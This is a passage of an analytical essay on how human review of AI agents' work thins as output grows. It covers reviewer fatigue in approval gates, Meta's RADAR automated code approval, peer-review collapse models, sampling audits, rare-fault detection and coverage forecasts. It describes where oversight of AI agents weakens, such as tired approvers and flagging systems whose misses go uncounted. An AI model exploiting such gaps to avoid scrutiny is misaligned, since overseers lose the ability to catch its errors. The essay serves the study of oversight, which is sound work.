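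In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) reach a related result for systems that decide most cases automatically and send the risky ones to experts. They prove that the best policy sends experts fewer cases when the backlog is longer. But at any given backlog, it sends more if the automatic system becomes less reliable. The effect can seem reversed in Bartolucci and Vivo's example because the riskier work there has already lengthened the queue. Wang and Rachev also prove that, beyond a critical load, no policy can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue finite. The organisation then has to add experts, take on fewer cases or accept more errors.

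In these models, reviewers skip work because their time is valuable elsewhere. They may also simply get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models an AI agent whose risky actions, such as deleting files or deploying code, need a person's approval. Automatic rules and a language model score each action for risk, and any action above a threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer catches the $n$th dangerous action sent for approval with probability

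$$q(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\, n - n_0)\bigr)$$

where $n$ counts safe and dangerous actions alike. With $n_0 = 25$, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 approvals, then loses two percentage points with each further one. From the 65th onwards, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran this on 125 actions, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked outright. Sending too few actions lets dangerous ones through automatically, while sending too many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous ones by mistake. The safest choice was in between:

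| Approvals before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The miss rates are high partly because Turan weighted the actions towards hard cases. The direction of the effect is more important, and it depends on two assumptions, one of which is that fatigue only accumulates, so the reviewer never recovers during the 125 actions. A team that gave its reviewers breaks or divided the approvals among several people could safely send more actions for review.

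The case for sending the reviewer fewer actions also depends on the risk score being better than chance. If the system chose actions at random, each additional approval would still give at least a one-in-five chance of catching a dangerous action, so sending everything would be safest. Sending fewer helps only if the actions left out are safer than average. The case for doing so is therefore weakest when nobody knows whether the risk score works.

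Turan measured none of this on people. He assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. One person labelled which actions were dangerous. To test whether such labels are objective, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict, and they agreed only moderately. He proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. The fitted curve could differ a lot between someone approving shell commands every few seconds and an engineer reading six pull requests a day.

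The human records don't settle the question either. Silent approvals doubled in the study by He and colleagues, as one would expect if reviewers were tired, but the study didn't measure how many errors those reviewers missed. Chen and Stratton's reviewers became more demanding as volume rose, but the load on each of them seems to have grown by less than a tenth, so many may never have been tired enough for it to show.

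## Can AI reviewers make up the shortfall?

AI reviewers don't tire, and an organisation can add them as quickly as it adds the agents whose work they check. They can help people review faster, for instance by summarising a change or running its tests, which raises human coverage. They can also approve some of the work themselves, which raises total coverage, the share checked by either people or machines, but human coverage then stays the same or falls. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review spread to most pull requests while human coverage was falling.

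### How fast the tools would have to improve

In the simplest model, coverage holds if review capacity grows as fast as output. Growth in capacity has two parts: growth in the hours that people spend on review, $n$, and growth in the amount they can check per hour, $a$. So coverage holds if

$$n + a \ge g$$

In the optimistic case, $a$ can keep up because the same models produce the work and help check it. A better model produces more work, but it may also explain that work more clearly, make fewer mistakes and find more of the ones that remain. If output doubles every year and the team hires nobody, its tools have to halve the time per check every year. As long as they do, people can check everything, however much the agents produce.

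A one-time improvement does much less. If a tool makes reviewers $F$ times as fast and then stops improving, it delays the fall to any given level of coverage by

$$\frac{\ln F}{g-k} = \log_2 F \times \text{net doubling time}$$

A tenfold gain therefore buys $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ net doubling times, and a hundredfold gain buys 6.6. The table applies this to some of the growth rates from earlier sections:

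| Net doubling time | Delay from a 2-fold gain | 10-fold gain | 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Google's API tokens) | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 13 months (load per reviewer, He and colleagues) | 1.1 years | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |
| 18 months (Mergify) | 1.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 3.8 years (Elsevier submissions) | 3.8 years | 12.6 years | 25 years |

If output grows slowly, one large improvement in AI review tools could be enough for a decade or more. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, permanently removing 95% of it postpones overload by 11.4 years. The tools have to keep improving if output doubles every year or so.

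Steady improvement in checking speed eventually reaches a human limit, though. If a check takes an hour today and the time halves every year, it takes under two minutes after five years and 3.5 seconds after ten, which is too short for anyone to judge a code change. By then the person is approving the machine's verdict, and it would be misleading to count the change as covered by human review.

To maintain total coverage, software must instead take over whole items. In the running example, the agents produce 3,200 items a week after three years and people can check 600, so software has to handle the other 81% on its own. That share must rise to 91% a year later and 95% the year after. In Gan's terms, the machine-checkable share has to keep rising, and each increase probably brings in harder items than the last.

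### Automated approval at Meta

Meta already lets software approve many changes to its code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews changes and merges the ones it approves. Over the previous year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. The significant lines of code per change merged by a person had risen by 105.9%. A falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

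Changes per developer were therefore doubling about every 20 months, close to the figure for Mergify. If both growth figures apply to the same changes, lines per developer tripled in a year, which means they doubled about every seven months.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. It excludes some, including changes to open-source code and to code covered by US financial-reporting law. The rest go through several filters. Fixed rules check things such as which files a change touches and whether Meta has vetted the tool that wrote it. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a failure in the live service. A language model then reads the code and approves the change only if every part falls into a category it treats as safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. A change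 that fails at any stage goes to a person.

How much risk RADAR accepts depends on the author. Changes written by people qualify by default only if their risk score puts them among the safest 5%. For changes written by RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine code maintenance, the limit is the safest 20%, or 50% when its instructions have a strong safety record. Each set of instructions must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and the number of changes it can land each day is capped.

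Approved changes written by RACER land without human review, after a delay in which someone can still reject them. An approved change written by a person can land immediately and get human review afterwards, or needs no human review if it meets stricter criteria.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, landed 331,720 of them, and reached 25,000 reviews a day. Compared with other changes, those RADAR reviewed caused production incidents a fiftieth as often, and developers later reverted (undid) them a third as often. The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long.

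About 26% of changes pass the checks for human-written code. If nobody had to review those changes, the one-time reduction in work would offset about nine months of growth at 51% a year. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the safest changes tend to be quick to review and people still review some of them after landing.

### What the incident rates show

RADAR's low incident rate doesn't show that its reviews are as good as a person's, because RADAR handles changes that Meta has selected for low risk. That selection alone can greatly lower the incident rate. As an example of how the risk score works, Adams and colleagues describe flagging the riskiest 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% then contain 40% of the bad changes, so their incident rate is 0.44 times the average ($0.4/0.9$), while the flagged group's is six times the average ($0.6/0.1$).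 The unflagged changes therefore cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even if both groups get the same review.

RADAR divides its changes differently, so this can't be compared directly with the factor of fifty. But its other filters also select safer changes, and selection could plausibly account for most of the difference. The rates cover all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land. People may have reviewed some of these, so the rates don't isolate the changes that only machines checked.

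One detail does support using AI reviewers. Experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is rather unclear. They made this judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that human review of these particular changes would have added little.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say that safety didn't suffer. But their figures combine all 535,000 changes, so readers can't compare results from before and after the threshold changed. A better test would send a random selection of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare them with the rest. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random.

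RADAR is good evidence that software can take over the easy part of a large review load. It provides much less evidence about the remaining changes, which are riskier and will make up a growing share of the reviewers' work.

### Models in which peer review collapses

In peer review, some researchers go further and argue that AI assistance is necessary. Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, model the feedback that Jessica describes, in which unreliable reviews encourage weak submissions and these add to the load. Their reviewers give each paper a score equal to its true quality plus a random error, whose variance grows when reviewers have too much to read:

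$$\sigma^2(S) = \sigma_0^2\left(1 + 2\max\left(0, \frac{S}{K}-1\right)\right)$$

$S$ is the share of potential authors who submit, $K$ is the share whose papers reviewers can handle without strain, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the error variance when nobody is overloaded. An author submits if the chance of acceptance times the value of acceptance is at least the cost of submitting.

Liu and Tan compare four scenarios, with cost as a share of the value of acceptance and quality on a scale from zero to one:

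| Scenario | Cost of submitting | Capacity $K$ | Base error $\sigma_0^2$ | Share who submit | Average accepted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 53% | 0.447 |
| Current trajectory | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 99.9% | 0.346 |
| Better review only | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 46% | 0.481 |
| Cheaper writing and better review | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 70% | 0.422 |

As AI writing tools lower the cost from 0.20 to 0.08, submissions rise gradually at first. About 70% of the way through that drop, submissions jump until nearly everyone submits. Liu and Tan find that roughly halving the base error reverses the collapse, but doubling review capacity doesn't. They conclude that reviewers need AI to make them more accurate, not just faster.

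That conclusion depends heavily on how they model capacity. The highest value of $K$ they tried is 0.70. With everyone submitting, the formula gives an error variance 1.9 times the base level, compared with 2.0 times in the pre-AI scenario they call healthy. Reviews would be about as accurate as before, so if the system stays collapsed, the main cause must be the ease of submitting. At $K = 1$ the extra error disappears, but they didn't test that value, so their results don't show what happens if capacity grows in step with submissions, as it did at ICLR.

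The venue in the model also accepts 25% of submissions, however many it gets. The 2025 model by Bergstrom and Gross, which Liu and Tan extend, has a fixed number of places. With fixed places, the acceptance rate would fall from 25% to about 13% as the share of authors who submit rose from 53% to 100%. That would discourage people with weak papers from submitting, and might make the tipping point less abrupt or remove it.

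The model also doesn't require the extra accuracy to come from AI. Editors could reduce the error by matching papers to reviewers more carefully, and a submission fee would directly raise the cost of submitting. Liu and Tan reject fees partly because fees would burden researchers who have little money. They also argue that limits on submissions don't make reviews more accurate, so such limits might delay the collapse but couldn't prevent it. In their model, though, a fee that kept the total cost at 0.20 would leave authors with the same incentives as before AI, when the system was healthy.

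You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, start from something very close to the coverage ratio. The share of claims that reviewers verify, $q$, is the field's capacity for verification divided by the effort that verifying every claim would take, up to a limit of one. Reviewers judge the rest by proxies, easy signals such as a small benchmark gain or an impressively technical appearance. Researchers divide their effort between sound work, $e$, and looking good, $1-e$, to maximise

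$$f(e) + (1-q)\,\gamma\,(1-e)$$

Here $f$ is the reward for sound work, with diminishing returns, and $\gamma$ is the reward for looking good when nobody verifies. Effort on sound work falls to zero if

$$(1-q)\,\gamma \ge f'(0)$$

where $f'(0)$ is the reward for the first bit of sound work. If looking good pays twice as much as that first bit, the collapse comes when coverage falls to 50%. If it pays 1.25 times as much, the collapse comes at 20%. If it pays less, there is no collapse even at zero coverage.

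You et al. call the collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if claims and the ease of imitation grow exponentially while verification capacity stays flat. But the collapse follows only if $\gamma$ eventually exceeds $f'(0)$, and they don't estimate either quantity for a real field. AI writing tools probably raise $\gamma$. If the first bit of sound work is worth a great deal, however, as it would be if $f$ were a square root, effort shrinks as coverage falls but never reaches zero.

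The same paper gives a formula for the correlation between papers' scores and their true value, which falls without a tipping point as coverage drops. If the proxies' errors vary as much as the papers' true value does, the correlation falls from 1 at full coverage to 0.89 at 50% and 0.78 at 19%. The formula assumes that every paper's score blends verified and unverified judgement. If each paper instead got one or the other, the figures would be 0.82 and 0.74. A conference could therefore still be choosing fairly good papers when its authors no longer found it worthwhile to do sound work.

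You et al. want AI to help verify more papers by rerunning code, repeating experiments with different random starting points and linking each claim to its evidence. They advise against training AI to predict reviewers' scores, since it would learn to rely on the same proxies as the reviewers. They also propose auditing accepted papers at random. If 5% of papers are audited, the prospect of an audit will deter an author from publishing a fragile result only if the loss from being exposed is more than 20 times the gain. The paper suggests publishing audit findings as corrections rather than punishments, but corrections might be too mild to deter anyone.

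### When people read the AI's review

A less drastic proposal keeps human reviewers on every paper. The journal *Management Science* received 22% more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) suggest that journals first give each submission an AI review, and that its authors respond. Human reviewers then see both the AI review and the response, and people still decide what to accept.

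In their model, each reviewer's report is a weighted average of the reviewer's own judgement and the AI review. The editor averages the reports, so the variance of the error in the final estimate is

$$\omega^2\, v_{AI} + (1-\omega)^2\, v_H$$

where $\omega$ is the weight that reviewers give to the AI review, $v_{AI}$ is the variance of its error and $v_H$ is that of the reviewers' combined own judgement. Extra reviewers reduce only the second term, because they all read the same AI review and pick up the same mistakes.

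In one example, three people reviewing without AI have an error variance of 0.476. With two people sharing the same total time and an AI review weighted at one fifth, the variance falls to 0.463, although the AI review is noisier than any single reviewer. The gain comes from adding the AI's opinion, and cutting a reviewer loses some of it. Bhargava and colleagues attribute part of the gain to giving each of the two reviewers more time, but their formula gives 0.385 if the journal keeps all three reviewers alongside the AI, with the same total time.

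On the same assumptions, three reviewers could match the original accuracy in about 36% less time, which would offset a little over two years of growth at 22%. Bhargava and colleagues illustrate a time saving of 10%, which would offset about six months of growth. Their figure comes from a different example, in which the AI review also makes reviewers more productive and two reviewers reach a lower error than the original three.

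These savings disappear if reviewers rely on the AI too much. If they give its review a weight of about 0.49 or more, the AI's error alone exceeds the original 0.476, and no amount of human time can bring the total back down to that level. Bhargava and colleagues therefore propose withholding the AI review from randomly chosen reviewers to measure how much it influences the others. Under this plan, human coverage measured by number of papers stays at 100%, though people may spend less time on each paper.

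### Who checks the checker?

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that AI review returns the work of checking to people. An AI reviewer can be wrong, so someone has to verify its verdicts. Another AI could do that, but its verdicts would need checking too. If a person is accountable for the result, the checking has to end with a person, whose time is limited. The argument applies to fields such as patent examination and peer review, where mistakes have serious consequences and no mechanical test can settle what is correct. *Flow-by-Flow* concedes that its argument would be weaker if mechanical tests could verify a growing share of the work.

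The best argument for AI reviewers is that people can check the reviewing system without rechecking each verdict. Programmers already rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, and almost never read the result. People could thoroughly check a random sample of the items an AI reviewer approved. If they check 300 and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are faulty. The sample needed is the same whether the system approves ten thousand items or ten million, so the human work no longer grows with output.

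This works if the organisation can accept a fixed *rate* of errors. It fails if it can accept only a fixed *number*. Suppose the running example's team can tolerate 32 faulty items a week. At 3,200 items a week this is 1%, and 300 checks are enough. At 32,000 items it is 0.1%, which takes 3,000 checks, or five weeks' work for all thirty reviewers. The required sample is about 9% of output in both cases, so human capacity has to grow as fast as output again. (The team could combine samples from several weeks, but only while the AI reviewer and the kind of work stay the same.)

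*Flow-by-Flow* argues that the number of errors, rather than the error rate, is what matters where errors do serious harm. If applications to a regulator triple while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. This seems right for a payroll company or a drug regulator, but a steady error rate may be good enough for an internal tool whose users can report a fault and get it fixed the same day.

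Auditors may also want to know what share of faults the AI reviewer catches, which is harder to measure when faults are rare. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them lowers the AI reviewer's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Finding 40 defects would take a random sample of about 2,000 items. Planting known errors is much quicker, but it tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It can still reveal weaknesses, as in a 2025 experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, cited by You et al., in which automatic review generators were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning.

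Meta's practice lies between the two positions. When a tool makes a fully specified change, such as replacing an old command with a new one throughout the code, engineers vet the tool once and RADAR skips the AI review of each result. Language models' output can vary, so RADAR reviews each change they write. Meta also stops RADAR from landing changes generated from instructions that recently caused an incident. This safeguard covers the system as a whole, but it catches a problem only after some harm is done.

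AI companies monitor their own agents in a similar way. At Anthropic, software screens every agent action on the main internal platform, and about 50 cases a week reach a person, or roughly one for every five million decisions. Human coverage is therefore close to zero, even though total coverage is complete. The number of flagged cases doesn't show how many the software missed. To estimate that, people would also have to examine a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

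## How many errors slip through as coverage falls?

Low coverage does little harm if the unchecked work is nearly always right. Escaped errors are faulty items that go into use before anyone catches the fault. Their number depends on coverage, how much work there is, how often it is faulty, and how good reviewers are at finding faults in the items they check.

Suppose AI agents produce $V$ items and a share $p$ of them are faulty, so there are $Vp$ faulty items. Reviewers check a share $c$ of the output. If they choose items without any hint of which ones are faulty, they also see a share $c$ of the faulty items, and they catch a share $d$ of those. The rest escape:

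$$\text{escaped errors} = V p\,(1 - c\,d)$$

Suppose a team's agents produce 1,000 items a week, and 1% of them, or ten, are faulty. If reviewers check every item and catch 60% of the faults, they catch six a week and miss four. The 60% is an assumption, but plausible. People who inspect goods typically make errors 20% to 30% of the time, according to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, and the careful code reviewers whom Kemerer and Paulk studied found more than half of the defects.

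Output then grows eightfold to 8,000 items a week, but the reviewers still check 1,000, so coverage falls to 12.5%. The agents have also improved, and only 0.25% of their items are faulty, or 20 a week. On average the reviewers see 2.5 of these and catch 1.5, so 18.5 escape. That is more than four times as many as before, although the error rate fell by three quarters.

| | At the start | After eightfold growth | Error rate needed to hold escapes at four |
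|---|---|---|---|
| Items per week | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.25% | 0.054% |
| Coverage | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Faulty items | 10 | 20 | 4.3 |
| Faults caught | 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Escaped errors | 4 | 18.5 | 4 |

The error rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, roughly an eighteenth of its starting value, to bring escaped errors back down to four. Most of that reduction (a factor of eight) offsets the growth in output, and a factor of 2.3 offsets the lost review. Losing the remaining review wouldn't let many more errors through, because the reviewers missed 40% of the faults even when they checked everything. From then on, escaped errors grow about as fast as output unless the error rate falls to compensate.

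A manager could easily miss all this because her reviewers now find 1.5 faults a week, down from six at the start, which looks like progress. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the broader point that institutions can respond only to the errors they detect.

The formula overestimates how many faults escape if reviewers can tell which items are risky. In Meta's illustration of its risk score, the riskiest tenth of changes contained 60% of those that cause incidents. If the 12.5% of items that our reviewers check contained 60% of the faults, 12.8 faults would escape instead of 18.5. The formula underestimates the number if reviewers favour short, simple items that are less likely to be faulty.

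### When a regulator falls behind

In the regulator example from *Flow-by-Flow*, harmful approvals rise by half because applications triple while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Suppose instead that applications still triple but each is half as likely to be harmful, and the agency can review only as many as before, so coverage falls to a third. If reviewers catch 60% of the harmful applications they examine, harmful approvals triple.

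The paper also simulates how soon an institution might run out of capacity, using 100,000 random sets of assumptions. Review takes up 10% to 50% of capacity at the start. Submissions grow by 10% to 27% a year, and the work per submission by 10% to 40%. Hiring and better tools add 10% to 20% of the original capacity each year. In the median run, the load exceeds capacity in year five, and by year ten reviewers can't handle 82% of the load.

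Limiting submissions per person, so that the total can at most double, leaves the median at year five. Adding a score that makes unusually long or complex submissions harder to file delays the median to year eight. Even with both measures, half the load exceeds capacity in year ten. With or without them, the share exceeding capacity passes 90% by year twenty.

These dates depend on assumed ranges, and *Flow-by-Flow* presents them that way. No direct evidence shows how fast the work per submission grows. If it doesn't grow at all, the limit on submissions alone prevents overload for the full 30 years. If applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, most of its advantage disappears.

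The simulation doesn't count errors, but combining it with the formula gives a rough estimate. At the midpoint of the assumed range, submissions grow about 5.5-fold in ten years. If reviewers then properly check 18% of submissions and still catch 60% of the errors in those, about 12 times as many errors escape as at the start. To prevent that increase, the error rate would have to fall by about 22% a year. AI systems may well improve that fast in some fields, so overload won't necessarily cause more harm. If output doubled every year, though, the error rate would have to fall by half annually.

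### Reviewers miss more when faults are rare

The detection rate probably falls below 60% as faults become rarer. Quality-control models usually assume a constant rate, according to *Integrating Human Factors Models into Statistical Quality Control*, although many studies have found that inspectors' errors change with the quality of what they inspect.

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Older work by Colquhoun and Baddeley had suggested that people find rare signals less often, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening the image stays up until the person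 moves on. A pull request does too. Looking away at the wrong moment is therefore not the only reason people miss rare targets. One explanation, given in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that they stop searching sooner.

Experts also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was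 a study, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

At a constant volume, a more accurate AI can let fewer errors through even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. In the 2005 experiment, people missed about 35 of the 500 targets per 1,000 images when targets were common, and three of the ten when they were rare. In our example, reviewers already miss 40% of faults, and at worst they would start missing all of them. Cutting the error rate by more than 60% would therefore reduce escapes if volume and coverage stayed the same.

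A lower detection rate matters most when coverage is high. At 12.5% coverage, halving the detection rate from 60% to 30% raises escapes only from 18.5 to 19.3. If reviewers checked all 8,000 items, the same drop would raise escapes from 8 to 14. Inattentive reviewers therefore do the most harm in organisations with a strict review gate.

Looking for a tumour is quite different from checking whether a program does what it should, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code. But some evidence from AI agents suggests that detection is hard to improve. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. A tool like that could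 raise coverage without changing the detection rate.

Paying reviewers for accurate results also works less well when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking an item at \$5 and gets a bonus if the item turns out to be right. If 1% of items are faulty and she would catch every fault, checking raises her chance of the bonus by one percentage point, so the bonus must exceed \$500 per item to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.25%, it must exceed \$2,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) attributes the general result to Bastani and Cachon and proposes a payment scheme that keeps reviewers working at a finite cost.

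Planting known faults might help, since the organisation decides how common they are. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms.

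Drury argues, in the paper by See and colleagues, that human detection becomes ineffective at defect rates of about one in a million. Manufacturers look for signs that the process has drifted, such as a change in a part's average size, before they find any defective parts. An AI team could track how often agents' first drafts fail tests, but it would have to establish whether that rate predicts how many errors get past review.

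### How much a small sample can tell

A team that checks a tiny share of its output can still estimate its fault rate quite precisely. As with audits of an AI reviewer, the precision depends on the size of the random sample and hardly at all on the share of output it covers.

Suppose 1% of items are faulty, and reviewers check 3,000 at random and find every fault in them. If the sample comes from 10,000 items, coverage is 30%, and their estimate of the fault rate will be within about 0.30 percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time. If it comes from ten million items, coverage is a thousand times lower, at 0.03%, but the margin of error only rises to about 0.36 points.

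If the reviewers find no faults, they can use the *rule of three*. When the true fault rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ random items all turn out to be sound is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The chance of finding no faults in $n$ items drops to 5% when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, where $p$ is the fault rate. So if reviewers check $n$ items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$. For 3,000 items, that limit is 0.1%.

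Drug-safety researchers use the same rule. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study planned to include 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could have been 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

A team can therefore have good evidence about overall quality even when coverage is low, so falling coverage alone is a poor reason for alarm. But that evidence is only as good as the checks. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, finding none in 3,000 items puts the upper limit on the fault rate at 0.17%, not 0.1%. If they catch 30%, the limit is 0.33%. Reviewers' tendency to miss rare faults matters here because a team relies on this limit precisely when it has found none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before reading much into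 a count of zero.

### The faults outside the sample

A random sample lets a team estimate how many items are faulty, but the team fixes only the faults it finds in the sample. If agents produce a million items a year, a fault rate just under 0.1% still means nearly 1,000 faulty items. A single fault that deletes a company's customer records may be unacceptable however low the average rate is.

If a fault of that kind occurs in one item out of 100,000, and reviewers check a random 3,000 of the 80,000 items that agents produce each week, they will see one such fault about every 33 weeks, even if they recognise every one they check. By then about 27 will have occurred, 26 of them outside the sample.

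*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that people can't evaluate every outcome of a large AI system, so the human oversight that the EU's AI Act calls for has to rely on samples. Rare outcomes are hard to detect this way and may be found too late. The paper concludes that human oversight is useful only for faults that recur systematically. These may make up a larger share of faults for AI than for human workers, because thousands of agents can run on the same model and make the same mistake. A team that finds one bad database command can search the rest of its code for others like it.

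Teams can check every high-risk item and sample the rest. In the example with 8,000 items a week, suppose 400 could do serious harm, such as changes to payroll or commands that delete data. At the same 0.25% error rate, one of these is faulty in an average week. If reviewers spread their 1,000 checks at random, 0.93 serious faults escape each week. If they check all 400 and sample 600 of the rest, 0.4 escape. The total number of escaped errors is still 18.5, but fewer than half as many are serious. The team learns a little less about its ordinary items, since finding no faults in 600 puts their error rate below 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

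A second review of the 400 would use 400 more checks and cut serious escapes to 0.16 a week if the second reviewer caught 60% of what the first had missed. The gain would probably be smaller. *Pairing human and machine vision in industrial inspection tasks* (1993) describes a "fault rate effect" in which inspectors detect fewer of the remaining defects at each reinspection. People who review work that an AI reviewer has already approved may have the same problem. Even at 0.16 a week, about eight serious faults a year would get through, so the team would also want backups and a delay before any deletion becomes permanent.

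## What do the models imply for 2027 to 2030, and which assumptions decide it?

If an organisation's reviewers have just enough time to check everything at the end of 2026, and its output then doubles every two years relative to its review capacity, coverage falls to 25% by the end of 2030. If output doubles every four months instead, coverage falls to 0.02%. Companies have reported growth rates close to both of these.

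| Net doubling time | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 | Closest measured series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71% | 50% | 35% | 25% | Changes per developer at Meta (20 months), pull requests per engineer at Mergify (18 months) |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | Pull requests per reviewer, He and colleagues (13 months) |
| 6 months | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | Google's API tokens (5.5 months), lines of code per developer at Meta (7 months) |
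| 4 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | Google's tokens across all products (4.4 months) |

These percentages are conditional on the net doubling time staying the same for four years. They are not forecasts, and none of the measured rates has lasted that long yet.

Unlike the per-person figures, the token totals don't account for hiring. This makes little difference at such high growth rates, because adding 10% more reviewers a year would lengthen a doubling time of 4.4 months only to 4.6 months. A bigger limitation is that most tokens never need review, so the last row probably describes very few review teams.

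The 13 months in the second row start in early 2025. The same company's load would belong in the first row if it were measured from January 2024. He et al. also treat the company's results as an upper bound, not an industry average, so most software companies are probably closer to the first row than the second.

Coverage can also fall in a way that the table doesn't capture. Bodkin and colleagues looked at public GitHub projects for AI research and development. For pull requests with no traceable AI use, the share that someone other than the author formally reviewed stayed near 80%, about the same as in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use. But for accounts that submit very large volumes, whether or not they use AI, the share was below 30%. If those accounts came to supply half of all pull requests, overall coverage would be about 55%, even though everyone else's work still got as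 much review as before. Coverage would then level off near 30% instead of halving again and again. (Reviewers did leave fewer comments per thousand lines on both AI and non-AI pull requests, so they may have been reading less carefully.)

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the 12-month row and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are rough judgements of what is plausible. Where the table varies the share of output that needs review, coverage means the fraction of that share that gets reviewed.

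| Assumption | Range | End of 2027 (base case 50%) | End of 2030 (base case 6.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | doubles every 6 to 24 months | 25% to 71% | 0.4% to 25% |
| Human time per item | rises 25% a year to falls 25% a year | 40% to 67% | 2.6% to 20% |
| Share of output that needs review | all of it to a fifth | 50% to 100% | 6.3% to 31% |
| Capacity growth | shrinks 10% a year to grows 20% a year | 45% to 60% | 4.1% to 13% |
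| Starting slack | capacity for 68% of the load to 150% | 34% to 75% | 4.3% to 9.4% |

By the end of 2030, the assumption about output growth changes the result 64-fold, human time per item about eightfold, the share that needs review fivefold, capacity growth threefold, and starting slack only about twofold. At the end of 2027, output growth still has the largest effect, but starting slack is second and capacity growth is last. How busy reviewers are now therefore matters a lot for next year's budget but very little for 2030.

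Other ranges would change the order of the assumptions in the middle of the ranking. A company that added 50% more reviewers every year would have 32% coverage at the end of 2030, slightly more than one that exempted four fifths of its output from review. Output growth seems likely to stay first under any reasonable ranges, because the measured rates differ so much.

The current drop in junior hiring probably won't by itself shrink review capacity by 2030, because the lag in Gan's model is long. Capacity could still fall sooner if reviewers leave or lose interest.

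Exempting work from review also has a limit. In the base case, the organisation would have to exempt 15 of every 16 items to check everything that still needs review at the end of 2030. Some of those exemptions would be mistakes, but coverage would still look complete.

### Why errors in growth rates compound

Suppose one forecaster believes that a team can initially check all its AI output, when it can check only 80%. A second forecaster is right about the starting coverage but believes that output doubles every 12 months, when it actually doubles every nine. Both predict 50% coverage for the end of 2027, but actual coverage is 40% in each case.

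Both forecasters predict 6.3% coverage for the end of 2030, but coverage turns out to be 5% in the first case and 2.5% in the second. The first forecaster's curve is about four months late throughout, because a wrong starting level only shifts the curve in time. The second forecaster's curve is four months late after one year and 16 months late after four.

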